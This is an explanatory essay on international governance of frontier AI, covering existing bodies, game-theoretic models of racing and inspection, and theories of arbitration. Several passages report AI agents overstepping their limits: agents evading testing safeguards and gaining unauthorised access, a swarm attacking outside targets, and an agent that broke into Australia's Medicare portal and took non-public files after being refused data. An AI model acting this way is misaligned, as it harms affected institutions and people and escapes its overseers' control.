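# International institutions for governing advanced AI, and the objection that third parties create new disputes

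## What international bodies for advanced AI exist, and what are they proposed to do?

International institutions for advanced AI are lasting bodies or sets of rules through which states try to manage frontier AI together. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. A small number of companies, chiefly in the United States and China, build these systems, but people use them almost everywhere. This mismatch is the usual argument for international rules. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) argues that accidents and misuse cross borders, so a government that regulates only its own developers may fail to protect even its own population. It also argues that competing states will probably regulate too little, because each stands to gain from moving fast.

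By December 2026 states had set up a scientific panel and a discussion forum at the United Nations, a human-rights treaty on AI, a network of government testing institutes and a new organisation in Shanghai. None of these can order an AI company to do anything. Political leaders and researchers have proposed bodies with more power. Critics object that such a body would create new disputes over its powers, neutrality and findings.

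### The vocabulary of disputes

A third party is a person or body outside a dispute whom the disputants ask to help settle it or set rules for them, or who claims the right to. For example, a teacher who steps in when two children fight over a swing is a third party, even if neither child called her.

In mediation, a third party helps disputants look for a solution, but they may refuse its proposals. The founding treaty of the International Organization for Mediation, *关于建立国际调解院的公约*, defines a mediator as someone who helps the parties towards a solution without any power to impose one. Its preamble adds that joining does not in itself oblige a state to submit any particular dispute.

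In adjudication, a court or arbitrator makes a decision that the disputants must accept. For example, a small-claims judge can order a garage to refund a customer for a botched repair, and the customer can sue without the garage's permission. Between states, a court or arbitrator normally needs the consent of both sides, and many treaties let each member decide whether to give it. The dispute clause of the ozone-layer convention (*Article 11* in UNEP's online text) is typical. Members first negotiate, and if that fails, they may jointly ask a third party to mediate. A state faces a binding procedure, such as arbitration, only if it has declared in writing that it accepts one. Otherwise the dispute goes to a conciliation commission, which can recommend a solution but cannot impose it.

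Verification means gathering evidence on whether a party keeps an agreement, as when a landlord inspects a flat before returning the deposit. Enforcement means penalizing a party that breaks a rule or ignores a ruling, as when a library blocks a borrower's card until she pays the fine. A body can have the power to verify but not to enforce, in which case it can publish evidence of a breach and do little else.

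In international relations, anarchy means the absence of a government above states, not disorder. A football game in a park without a referee is a small anarchy. The players know the rules and mostly keep them, but when two of them disagree about a handball, no player has authority over the others.

### Seven jobs for an international body

A body for AI could do any of seven jobs. It could assess the science, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for the climate. It could give states a regular place to talk. It could set standards, such as which tests a developer must run before releasing a model. It could verify that states or companies meet the standards, settle disputes about them, and enforce them. And it could build AI itself, as a joint project of several states. Some of these jobs require member states to give up much more than others. For example, a government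 gives up far more by letting foreign inspectors into a data centre than by sending a delegate to a conference.

Much of the language for these jobs comes from two 2023 papers. In one, Ho and colleagues, who included staff of Google DeepMind and OpenAI as well as academics, listed eight functions and grouped them into four model institutions. A Commission on Frontier AI would bring experts to a shared position on opportunities and risks, as the IPCC does on climate change. An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help governments apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Its precedents are the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material. A Frontier AI Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that gives poorer societies access to advanced systems, as Gavi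 does with vaccines. An AI Safety Project would pool researchers, models and compute (the chips and processing used to train or run AI systems) for safety research, as CERN pools physicists and accelerators.

Ho and colleagues are more cautious about inspection than the slogan "an IAEA for AI" suggests. In a table matching functions to aims, they marked compliance monitoring "yes" only for managing geopolitical risk, and "maybe" for the safe development and use of AI. They also named an obstacle for each proposed institution: politics could capture the Commission, states might see no reason to join the Governance Organization, the Collaborative would spread technology with military uses, and companies might refuse to give the Safety Project access to their models.

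Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, reviewed 49 proposals for new AI bodies and sorted them into seven models:

- scientific consensus-building
- political consensus-building and norm-setting
- coordination of policy and regulation
- enforcement of standards or restrictions
- stabilisation and emergency response
- international joint research
- distribution of benefits or access

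They use "institution" broadly, to cover informal clubs such as the G7 as well as formal organisations with charters. They also treat founding new bodies as only one approach among several. Governments can instead rely on the reach of their own laws abroad, as the European Union often does, apply existing international law to AI, or give the work to existing organisations. They think states have lately favoured these easier options, and that people who propose new organisations tend to underrate how much has changed since governments founded the old ones.

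Neither scheme provides for settling disputes. Four of the eight functions in Ho and colleagues' list fall under rulemaking and enforcement: setting standards, helping to apply them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as chips. Maas and Villalobos include a model for enforcement but none for adjudication. This is a gap because an effective inspectorate will sooner or later report a breach that the accused state denies, and somebody will then have to decide who is right. Even a body that only assesses evidence may run into disputes. Maas and Villalobos warn that, as long as the evidence on AI's risks stays inconclusive, a scientific panel might provoke disagreement among researchers instead of the consensus its founders hoped for.

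Later proposals specify how rules would be enforced, mostly by restricting access to chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an International AI Agency that would harmonise and monitor national rules for frontier AI and certify states whose rules are adequate. States without a certificate could not import advanced chips. The paper also proposes a joint project in which the United States and its allies would train frontier models. In both plans, the incentive to take part is access to hardware that almost no country can make for itself. Because the agency could block a state's chip imports by withholding a certificate, states would have a strong reason to dispute its decisions.

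### What exists in December 2026

The UN has the widest membership but the least power. On 26 August 2025 the General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Xinhua's *联合国大会通过决议设立全球人工智能治理新机制* (潘, 2025) reported that the panel's 40 experts would assess the risks, opportunities and effects of AI and present a yearly report to the Dialogue, in Geneva in 2026 and in New York in 2027. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the developing countries of the Group of 77 and China, asked for full participation and respect for sovereignty. Denmark's delegate, speaking for the EU, welcomed a source of shared knowledge. The article does not report either delegate mentioning binding rules.

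The Dialogue held its first session in July 2026. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, argues that these UN initiatives cannot produce binding law on AI and that nobody at the UN is discussing a treaty to regulate it. He is scathing about the UN in general, but his first claim is well supported because the General Assembly asked the panel to assess and the Dialogue to discuss.

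The closest thing to binding international law on AI is the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, and the convention is open to states outside Europe. In June 2026, the entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* in Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, listed 20 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The text adopted by the Council's ministers (Council of Europe, 2024) requires five ratifications for the convention to enter into force, including three from Council member states. It lets parties settle disputes through negotiation or any other peaceful means they choose, and designates no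 court to decide them.

The convention applies to companies only through its members' laws. Each member must address the risks that private firms create, but it may choose how. According to the declarations in Verdragenbank, Norway will apply the convention's main chapters to private firms, Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", and the EU will use its AI Act, which covers firms that sell, supply or use AI systems inside the Union. The convention therefore has little effect on a developer that does no business in a member's territory.

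National AI safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models, have worked together in an international network since November 2024. They compare methods and run joint tests. The network is not based on a treaty and has no authority of its own over developers.

The newest body is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China proposed it in 2025, and representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 in Shanghai, where it will be based. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan and Laos among the founders. Eight more states, including Iran and Vietnam, signed at the end of July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). By November the total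 was 38, according to a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman in La Verità's *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale. L'Europa resta indietro*. No G7 or EU country was among the original signatories, as The Business Times noted in *The real purpose of Waico, China's AI club*.

WAICO's founding agreement, which Magliveras has analysed, limits its work to civilian AI. Its functions are to match supply and demand for AI among members, to help them build capacity, to align their strategies, rules and technical standards, to encourage joint research and open-source work, and to cooperate with the UN and other organisations. Its two organs are a Secretariat and a Council, which takes the decisions. If every effort to reach consensus fails, the Council decides by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting. An outvoted member can leave on a year's notice.

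Magliveras describes no court, inspectors or sanctions beyond these provisions. He does not discuss every article, though, and WAICO's treaty may include a clause on disputes about its own meaning, as treaties commonly do. Such a clause would cover disagreements between members over the text, but would not amount to a power to rule on how a company trains its models. Magliveras thinks WAICO could go on to adopt legally binding principles without a new treaty. That seems doubtful given the functions he lists, which are to align, coordinate and build consensus, although a Council that can outvote its members might try.

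It is less clear whether WAICO legally exists yet. The agreement takes effect after three ratifications. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026, according to the decision published in Beijing Daily (北京日报, *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定*, 2026), and the foreign ministry's spokesman said that China was the first to do so. Russia has also accepted the agreement. The Russian business site Клерк.ру gives 26 November 2026 as the date of entry into force (*Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*), but it gives the same date for the Russian government's decree and may have confused the two. Delegates have already met in Beijing for a first summit, where Iran's representatives proposed a department for AI ethics and attacked "unilateral coercive measures" that restrict access to technology (Tehran Times, *Iran proposes WAICO to establish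 specialized department on AI ethics*).

The table sets these bodies against the seven jobs.

| Job | What exists in December 2026 | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Assess the science | UN Scientific Panel: 40 experts, yearly report | Advice only |
| Convene states | UN Global Dialogue; WAICO's Council | The Dialogue makes no binding rules; WAICO had no G7 or EU country among its original signatories |
| Set standards | Council of Europe convention; WAICO's work on aligning rules and technical standards | The convention had one ratification in June 2026 and reaches companies only through members' own laws |
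| Verify | No international inspectorate; the network of AI safety institutes shares testing methods | The network cannot demand access to a model |
| Settle disputes | No court or tribunal for AI; members of the Council of Europe convention negotiate | No binding ruling without the consent of both sides |
| Enforce | No international body; single states use export controls and their own laws | Reach depends on each state's market and supply chains |
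| Build AI jointly | WAICO encourages joint research and open-source projects | No international body trains frontier models |

### What leaders have proposed, and where Washington and Beijing stand

The most prominent proposal of 2026 came from the leaders of Finland and Norway. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 21 September 2026), 22 leaders cite recent cases in which AI systems got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. They ask companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluators with enough access to judge the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN member states to consider founding an international body that could set standards, "enable verification" and call governments together whenever a model passes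 a capability threshold, which is a measured level of AI ability at which a rule or procedure begins to apply.

That wording covers three of the seven jobs, one of them only partly, since a body can "enable" verification without sending inspectors. The leaders do not mention settling disputes or enforcement. They also do not say who would test whether a model has crossed a threshold, the finding a developer's home government would have most reason to contest.

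The signatories come from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, and from the European Commission. The United States, China, the United Kingdom and France were not on the list at the launch, although the text remains open to other leaders. Some governments evidently see no need to choose between blocs. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa, which are also on the list, had joined WAICO two months earlier. Kazakhstan's president, who signed the Call in person, had said in Shanghai that WAICO could become a leading institution for global AI.

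Other appeals remain at the same stage, including the Paris Call for AI Security. On 23 November 2026, a summit in Bridgetown also called for a framework on AI risk within a year.

The American government opposes global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief adviser on science and technology, rejected it in February 2026. The United States signed the Council of Europe convention in September 2024, under the previous administration, but had not ratified it by June 2026. It has been more willing to talk directly with China, and the two governments announced a dialogue on AI in late September.

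China's official position is nearly the opposite. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that President Xi Jinping presented WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. The foreign ministry's account, *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026), describes an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, attended the signing and told the conference in Shanghai the next day that every nation needs a seat at the table. The functions in the WAICO agreement concern access, capacity and common standards. Xi also warned at the conference against "overstretching the national security concept", which The Business Times took as a rebuke to American policy. China does not offer in these statements to open its laboratories to foreign inspectors.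 The two governments disagree about whether global bodies should exist, but neither has publicly offered to put its own developers under one.

### Whether any body can bind a frontier developer worldwide

No existing international body can make rules that bind a company everywhere. That would require either a treaty that all the relevant states had joined and written into their own law, or an authority with direct power over firms. The UN bodies advise and discuss. The Council of Europe convention works only through its members' laws. WAICO coordinates governments, and the country where many of the leading developers are based is not a member.

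The rules with the widest reach come from individual governments and the EU. A developer must obey the law of the state where it works, and the AI Act applies to a foreign firm once it puts its system on the European market, though the firm can avoid the Act by staying out of that market. A few governments can also exert control through the supply of chips. By 2023, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands had restricted sales of certain AI chips and chip-making machines to China. Ho and colleagues list those export controls as the only existing international effort to control the inputs of AI. China never agreed to them, and no neutral body hears its complaints about them. Writers who propose an international agency want chip controls of this kind to rest on terms that the states subject to them could accept.

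## Why might rivals want a third party to set rules for AI?

A government or company that joins an international body gives up some freedom, so it needs a reason to join. Advocates of common rules for frontier AI point to three problems: harm can cross borders, racing discourages caution, and outsiders cannot easily check whether anyone is keeping a promise to be careful.

### Harm abroad, a race, and promises that are hard to check

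Economists call the harm that one party's decision does to outsiders an externality. When a tannery saves money by dumping waste into a river, it harms the town downstream, which has no vote on the tannery's licence. Ho and colleagues describe the dangerous capabilities of advanced AI as a source of global externalities. By October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about security incidents in which its AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) did things nobody had intended, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. An American regulator answers to American voters, so it has weaker reasons to protect people in other countries.

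Even a government that wants to protect everyone might hold back from strict rules at home, because they could give a rival the lead. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, saw signs of this in the United States and China. Senior American legislators had opposed safety proposals, sometimes arguing that overly strict regulation would cede ground to China. The Chinese government had retreated from its own stricter proposals, amid talk that failing to develop was the greatest threat to security.

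The two governments could promise each other to be careful, but a satellite photograph of a data centre does not show which model the chips are training or whether anybody tested it. Baker and colleagues argue that states may refuse to limit their own AI if they cannot confirm that others are doing the same. An inspector would have to establish that a state had described its declared computing accurately and had no undeclared computing elsewhere. Baker and colleagues think this will eventually be possible, though engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the tools.

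Rivals could in principle inspect each other, but an inspector who sees enough to check a model may also see enough to copy it. Few companies would show their code to a competitor's government. A third party could report whether a developer had followed the rules without passing on what it saw.

### A game with two developers

A small game shows how the race and the lack of an inspector are connected. Two rival developers, A and B, each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between Careful (run every safety test before release) and Fast (skip most of them). The numbers show how good each outcome is for each developer, all things considered, with A's number first.

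| | B is Careful | B is Fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is Careful** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A is Fast** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If developer B is careful, developer A gets a payoff of 3 by being careful too and 4 by going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 by being careful and 2 by going fast. Going fast is better by 1 either way, so A goes fast. B reasons the same way, so they get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 each they would get if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Talking beforehand does not solve it, since each developer would still gain by breaking its word.

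If an inspector catches a fast developer with probability *p*, and the penalty lowers its payoff by *L*, the expected payoff from going fast falls by *pL*. Against a careful rival, A can expect 4 − *pL* from going fast or 3 from being careful. Against a fast rival, it can expect 2 − *pL* or 1. Careful is the better choice in both cases once *pL* exceeds 1.

If the inspector catches half of all cheats, the penalty must be more than 2. If she catches a quarter, it must be more than 4, the entire payoff from being the only fast developer. A penalty of less than 1, such as a day of bad headlines, deters nobody even if she catches every cheat.

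Both developers have a selfish reason to want this inspector. When both are careful, the inspector penalizes neither, and each gets 3 instead of 2. A accepts the threat of a penalty because B then faces it too.

The model assumes that everyone agrees on what counts as careful, that the inspector costs nothing and never accuses a careful developer, and that someone can penalize a careless one. It includes only two developers, with identical payoffs, and leaves out the public. If each fast developer also did damage abroad, the case for restraint would be stronger than the developers' payoffs alone indicate.

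The payoffs might also be wrong. Suppose a lone fast developer gets only 2.5, because a serious accident would ruin it along with everyone else. Each developer then does best by matching its rival, whether the rival is careful or fast. Good evidence that the other is being careful is enough to keep each developer careful, without a penalty. A developer that believes racing could end in catastrophe may be in this easier game, but it would also have to believe that its rival sees the same danger.

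Repetition also changes the result. Suppose the developers play round after round, and each stays careful until it learns that the other went fast, then goes fast for good. A developer that cheats gains 1 now but, once discovered, loses 1 in every later round, getting 2 instead of 3. Let *w*, between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer gives to the next round relative to the present one. The later losses add up to *w* + *w*² + *w*³ + …, or *w*/(1 − *w*). If the other developer always finds out, cheating brings no net gain once *w* reaches one half. If the other developer finds out with probability *p*, the expected loss falls to *pw*/(1 − *w*), and *w* must reach 1/(1 + *p*). With a one-in-four chance of discovery, that threshold is 0.8.

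So an inspector who can only publish her findings may still keep rivals honest, provided they expect to go on dealing with each other. That condition may not hold for AI. If one developer expects to pull so far ahead that later rounds no longer matter, *w* falls and the threat of retaliation no longer deters it. And if both know which round will be the last, both will go fast in it. Neither then has a reason to be careful in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

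### What the companies say, and why critics distrust it

In July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that each company and each country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means of pacing automated AI development. Axios described this situation with a term from game theory in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

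The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz stressed in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories wanted governments to prepare for a possible slowdown, not to order one. They did not ask for an international agency. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter as companies. Mowshowitz quotes a rough count that the signatories made up about 4% of the staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, although they included several chief scientists.

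Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, went further in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He was concerned that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside targets that summer. He proposed embedding outside evaluators in each company, which Anthropic would do on its own, then coordination among companies in democracies, and finally an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought coordinated pacing would provide more time while preserving developers' commercial advantage and the United States' lead.

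OpenAI paused some of its training after the summer's attack without waiting for its competitors, Axios reported, so the claim that the companies "cannot slow down alone" is too strong. They can fairly claim that a long one-sided slowdown would seriously harm them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had a long slowdown in mind when he wrote that no lab had solved alignment (getting an AI system to do what people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer". Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes him.

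Critics suspect that the leaders in AI want rules that will hurt their competitors more than themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he says, but argues that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which is ahead in the race and preparing to go public. According to Karpf, Amodei wants governments to require everyone to run the tests that Anthropic already runs. The Chinese newspaper Global Times, quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, called pacing an attempt to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies".

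The suspicion fits some of the proposals better than others. A fixed cost, such as a compulsory audit, is negligible for a company with billions in revenue but may put a start-up out of business, unless the rule applies only above a capability threshold. A limit on the speed of frontier development mostly restricts the leading companies. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes both kinds of rule, with testing and auditing alongside speed limits to stop AI from fully taking over its own development. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls on China while seeking China's cooperation on safety, and calls a complete pause "infeasible and undesirable". A Chinese official could reasonably read that as an offer for both countries to slow down while China stays behind.

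*Donald Trump is trying to rename AI*, in The Indian Express, points out that nobody can settle from outside what Amodei's motives are, and that the case for common rules does not depend on them. It argues that a few firms' internal policies, under competitive pressure, should not be the only rules for such a far-reaching technology. Karpf's objection does matter for who should write the rules. If the companies in the race have an interest in every detail, that is a reason to have someone else draft them.

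### Whether institutions change what states do

Governments have the same worry about each other, and political scientists have long argued over whether an institution can ease it. Robert Keohane's *After Hegemony* (1984) makes the classic case that it can. It starts from the idea in economics that if bargaining took no effort and everyone knew the facts, the parties would find every deal that benefits them all without an authority pushing them. Real governments miss such deals because negotiation is slow and each is unsure what the others are doing. States therefore create institutions to make agreements easier to reach and to supply information.

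Ten governments that wanted matching rules on safety tests could negotiate 45 separate agreements, one for each pair, or they could sign one text with agreed definitions and let a secretariat collect everyone's reports. Even without the power to punish, the secretariat would help in the repeated game by raising *p*, the chance that a government's partners find out if it cheats.

John Mearsheimer replied in "The False Promise of International Institutions" (1994) that institutions mostly reflect the distribution of power. Strong states build them to serve their own interests and ignore them when those interests change. He added that states which fear one another care who gains more from a deal, since a rival can turn its larger gains into military strength.

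The Careful/Fast game shows why this last point matters. Suppose each side cares only about its lead, meaning its own number minus its rival's. Mutual caution and mutual speed are then both worth 0 (3 − 3 and 2 − 2), while a lone fast developer gets a lead of 3. Since mutual caution is now no better than a race, neither side has a reason to set up an inspector. If an outsider imposed one anyway, the expected penalty for speed would have to exceed 3 instead of 1.

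President Trump's remark that "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports it, is close to this way of counting. Yet Washington also agreed with Beijing in September on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which makes sense only if both expect to gain from it. The hotline is consistent with both theories, since it makes information easier to get, as Keohane would expect, and takes no power from either government, as Mearsheimer would. Keohane and Lisa Martin answered Mearsheimer in 1995 that governments would hardly put so much effort into institutions that made no difference. That is a fair point about institutions in general, but it gives little reason to expect the United States or China to accept one that could stop it from training a model.

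### Disagreement without bad faith

Companies might need a common authority even if the people running them were less self-interested. In "Why Even Morally Perfect People Would Need Government" (1995), the philosopher Gregory Kavka argued that people who always try to do what is right would still need a government, because their knowledge would be limited. They would disagree about facts, about which rights people have, and about what to do when rights conflict. They would come into conflict even when each acted sincerely, so they would need a common way to make rules and settle disputes.

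Two developers who care only about safety can still disagree about what is safe. One might think a worrying test result shows a dangerous ability, while the other thinks the test is faulty. One might believe that publishing a model lets more people find its flaws, while the other believes it helps criminals. A penalty for going fast does not help them, because they disagree about which of them is being careful. The inspector in the game could do her job only because somebody had already decided what counted as careful.

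Kavka's argument supports a shared procedure for settling disagreements more strongly than it supports one with the power to enforce its decisions. Two friends who cannot agree on a restaurant can toss a coin, and neither needs to be able to force the other to go. His argument is also about individuals, so applying it to states relies on a domestic analogy, the inference that states need a common authority because individuals do. Even with such an authority, well-meaning parties may disagree about its decisions.

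### The Medicare files

A dispute between OpenAI and the Australian government in 2026 had some of this character. OpenAI had set an internal agent to research public spending on medicine. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent failed to get non-public data from one government institute and turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It broke in and retrieved non-public files. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out day by day, show how slowly the news travelled:

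- **12 August:** By this date OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of past agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address for tip-offs from the public.
- **11 September:** Staff at the agency noticed the email.
- **15 September:** The agency confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office learned of the breach.

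The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, disclosed the breach on 24 September. He called the situation "obviously unacceptable" and said he was deeply disappointed by the delay (Cyprus Mail, *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal*, 2026). OpenAI replied that it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Three days earlier, Australia had joined the leaders' call for international oversight of frontier AI (Infosecurity Magazine, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026).

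The two sides had no agreed forum. The closest thing to one was a parliamentary committee in Australia, the country whose government was complaining. The committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined to attend, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, went instead and apologised. He said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

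No rule set how soon OpenAI had to report. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said the company had been trying to devise a standard for its own voluntary disclosures and would welcome a legal duty because that would set "clear expectations". A company that wants to check the facts first and a government that wants to be told at once can both be acting in good faith and still need somebody to set the deadline.

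An international body could have set a reporting deadline in advance. If a treaty had required a report to a named office in each country within three days of discovery, Australia would have heard almost four weeks sooner. The article in The Indian Express similarly proposes a shared international registry of serious incidents with a fixed period for reporting. Such a rule would not have shortened the eight weeks before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done.

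A body with access to OpenAI's records could also have checked the claim about patient data. Services Australia searched its own logs, but it depended largely on OpenAI for information about what the agent had done. With more than 100 organisations affected worldwide, one independent examination would have been cheaper than dozens of separate ones, and more useful to victims in countries where OpenAI has less incentive to cooperate.

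National law can do much of this. In November Albanese announced compulsory reporting and a regulator that can evaluate models and impose penalties, as part of legislation planned for 2027, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. OpenAI will probably take such a law seriously because it wants to do business in Australia. A poorer country with a small market has less to bargain with.

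The Medicare case was also an easy one, because OpenAI reported the breach itself, admitted the delay and sent an executive to apologize. If a company had denied everything with its home government's support, Australia could have done little more than complain and point to its own logs. An international body could then have helped only if it had access to the company's records and if the company or its government had some reason to accept its findings.

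## How can a third party settle disputes when it has no police?

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between states, cannot arrest a minister or seize a bank account, so a losing state has to decide whether to obey. If it refuses, the winner can turn to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action. The court also needs the states' consent, and the NUS Centre for International Law's *Remembering Peace in a Time of War* notes that states have made many exceptions to theirs. Even so, 92 countries risked losing by taking part in 134 cases in the court's first seventy years or so.

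### Why a loser might obey

A third party can correct the disputants' beliefs about what they would gain from a war. Suppose two countries claim an island worth 100 to each, and a war would do 15 worth of damage to each. If each gives itself a 70% chance of winning, each expects 70 − 15 = 55 from war and will accept no smaller share. The two demands add up to 110, so no division satisfies both. If a third party convinces them that the odds are even, each expects only 35 from war, and an equal split, worth 50, is better for both than fighting. Robert Gates tried something similar as an American envoy to India and Pakistan in 1990, when he shared American intelligence and war-gaming to persuade both governments that neither would gain from a war.

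A ruling can also give the parties one outcome to coordinate on. Suppose two fishing fleets claim the same small bay. If both sail in, they collide, and if both stay away, nobody catches anything. When a judge awards the bay to the first fleet, the second captain expects the first to sail in, so he does better by staying out to avoid a collision. The economist Thomas Schelling called such an outcome a focal point, meaning one that people settle on because each expects the others to. Richard McAdams and Janice Nadler tested the idea in 2005 with a laboratory game of this kind. A third party's announcement changed what players did even though it didn't affect their payoffs.

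The reasons for picking the outcome hardly matter. *Arbitration in Anarchy* (Ferejohn, Ginsburg and Holden, 2020) describes an ancient case that illustrates this. Two Greek cities claimed a temple that lay between them. The Oracle of Delphi awarded it to whichever city first made a sacrifice there, with both parties setting out from their own territory at sunrise on the same day. The race could not show which city deserved the temple, but it had one winner, and everybody could see which city had won.

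Leaders may also want someone to blame. A president who gives up land in negotiations looks weak at home, but if a court awards the land to the neighbour, she can say that the judges left her no choice. Simmons (2002), in *Capacity, Commitment, and Compliance*, found that governments that could not get concessions past their domestic opponents were more likely to commit to arbitration. Allee and Huth (2006) used regressions on twentieth-century territorial disputes to compare this "political cover" explanation with two others, based respectively on power and focal points, and found considerable support for political cover.

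Finally, defiance damages a government's reputation at home and abroad. In Simmons's account, governments deciding whether to comply weigh that damage against the value of what the ruling takes away. A government that would lose 10 by obeying and 20 in other states' trust by refusing will obey, but it will refuse if obeying would lose it 100.

### A model of arbitration without a state

Ferejohn and colleagues built a game to show how arbitration could work without any power to enforce rulings. Identical players meet in random pairs and compete for a prize. Beforehand, each decides whether to spend resources to become strong, and neither can see what the other chose. If they fight, players of equal strength split the prize, while a strong player takes all of it from a weak one. Both players lose something by fighting, and a weak player loses more. A player who backs down gets no part of the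 prize but avoids the losses from fighting.

A second version of the game adds an arbitrator who can tell how strong each player is. If both agree to use her, she divides the prize as a fight would have, but the players lose less in the process. Suppose the prize is 100, fighting reduces a strong player's payoff by 40, and arbitration reduces each player's payoff by 30. Two strong players split the prize, so each gets 50 − 40 = 10 by fighting and 50 − 30 = 20 through arbitration. A weak player who faces a strong one gets none of the prize either way, but arbitration reduces his payoff less than a fight would.

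An arbitrator without police can settle a dispute by choosing a ruling that the loser could not improve on by fighting. Such rulings depend on the balance of power rather than on who is right, so they are only as fair as that balance. Strong players also refuse arbitration more often than weak ones, so a weak player whose offer of arbitration is refused concludes that the opponent is probably strong and backs off.

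Ferejohn and colleagues argue that arbitration works only if both parties are willing to come, both prefer the settlement to resuming the fight, and the arbitrator has a reason to do the work. Their equations cover only the parties' choices, so they use examples to argue that the arbitrator would want the job. In the *Iliad*, the elders who judge a murder case compete for two bars of gold. A mafia boss in Milan, known as the Uncle, settled disputes for a fee. Norway improved its reputation by mediating between Israel and the Palestinians. Herodotus tells of Deioces, a village judge among the Medes whose fairness drew cases from the whole country. When he stopped hearing them, robbery spread, and the Medes made him king.

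It is less certain that real-world arbitrators can do without power. Ferejohn and colleagues counted 114 completed arbitrations in ancient Greece and found that experts, rather than kings, conducted 50 of them, so an arbitrator did not always need an army. But Eric Grynaviski and Amy Hsieh argued in 2015 that the disputing cities usually belonged to the same federation or lived under the influence of a dominant power. If so, there was still a stronger party in the background. Ferejohn and colleagues think instead that successful arbitration helped create the hierarchy.

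Their paper, a working draft, also concludes that the option of arbitration leads more players to become strong, because it lowers the cost of contests for those who would otherwise fight. Its formulas suggest the opposite. With the prize still at 100, the costs still at 40 and 30, a fight costing a weak player 45, and becoming strong costing 40, the formulas make 62% of players strong without arbitration and 55% with it. The draft's conclusion seems to depend on a reversed inequality in the appendix. Arbitration might still encourage an arms race for reasons outside the model, but the draft does not prove it. Ferejohn and colleagues say they could not establish whether arbitration makes fights more or less common overall.

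### The record on courts and clear law

Most of the statistical evidence comes from disputes over land, rivers and sea, where one state's gain is the other's loss. Mitchell and Hensel (2007) chose such disputes for *International institutions and compliance with agreements* because they are a hard test of whether states keep their agreements. They found that states were more likely to comply when an international institution had actively helped settle the dispute, particularly when its decision was binding. They also published *Compliance with ICJ/PCIJ Decisions on Territorial, River, and Maritime Issues*, a case-by-case list covering the rulings of the ICJ and its predecessor up to May 2007.

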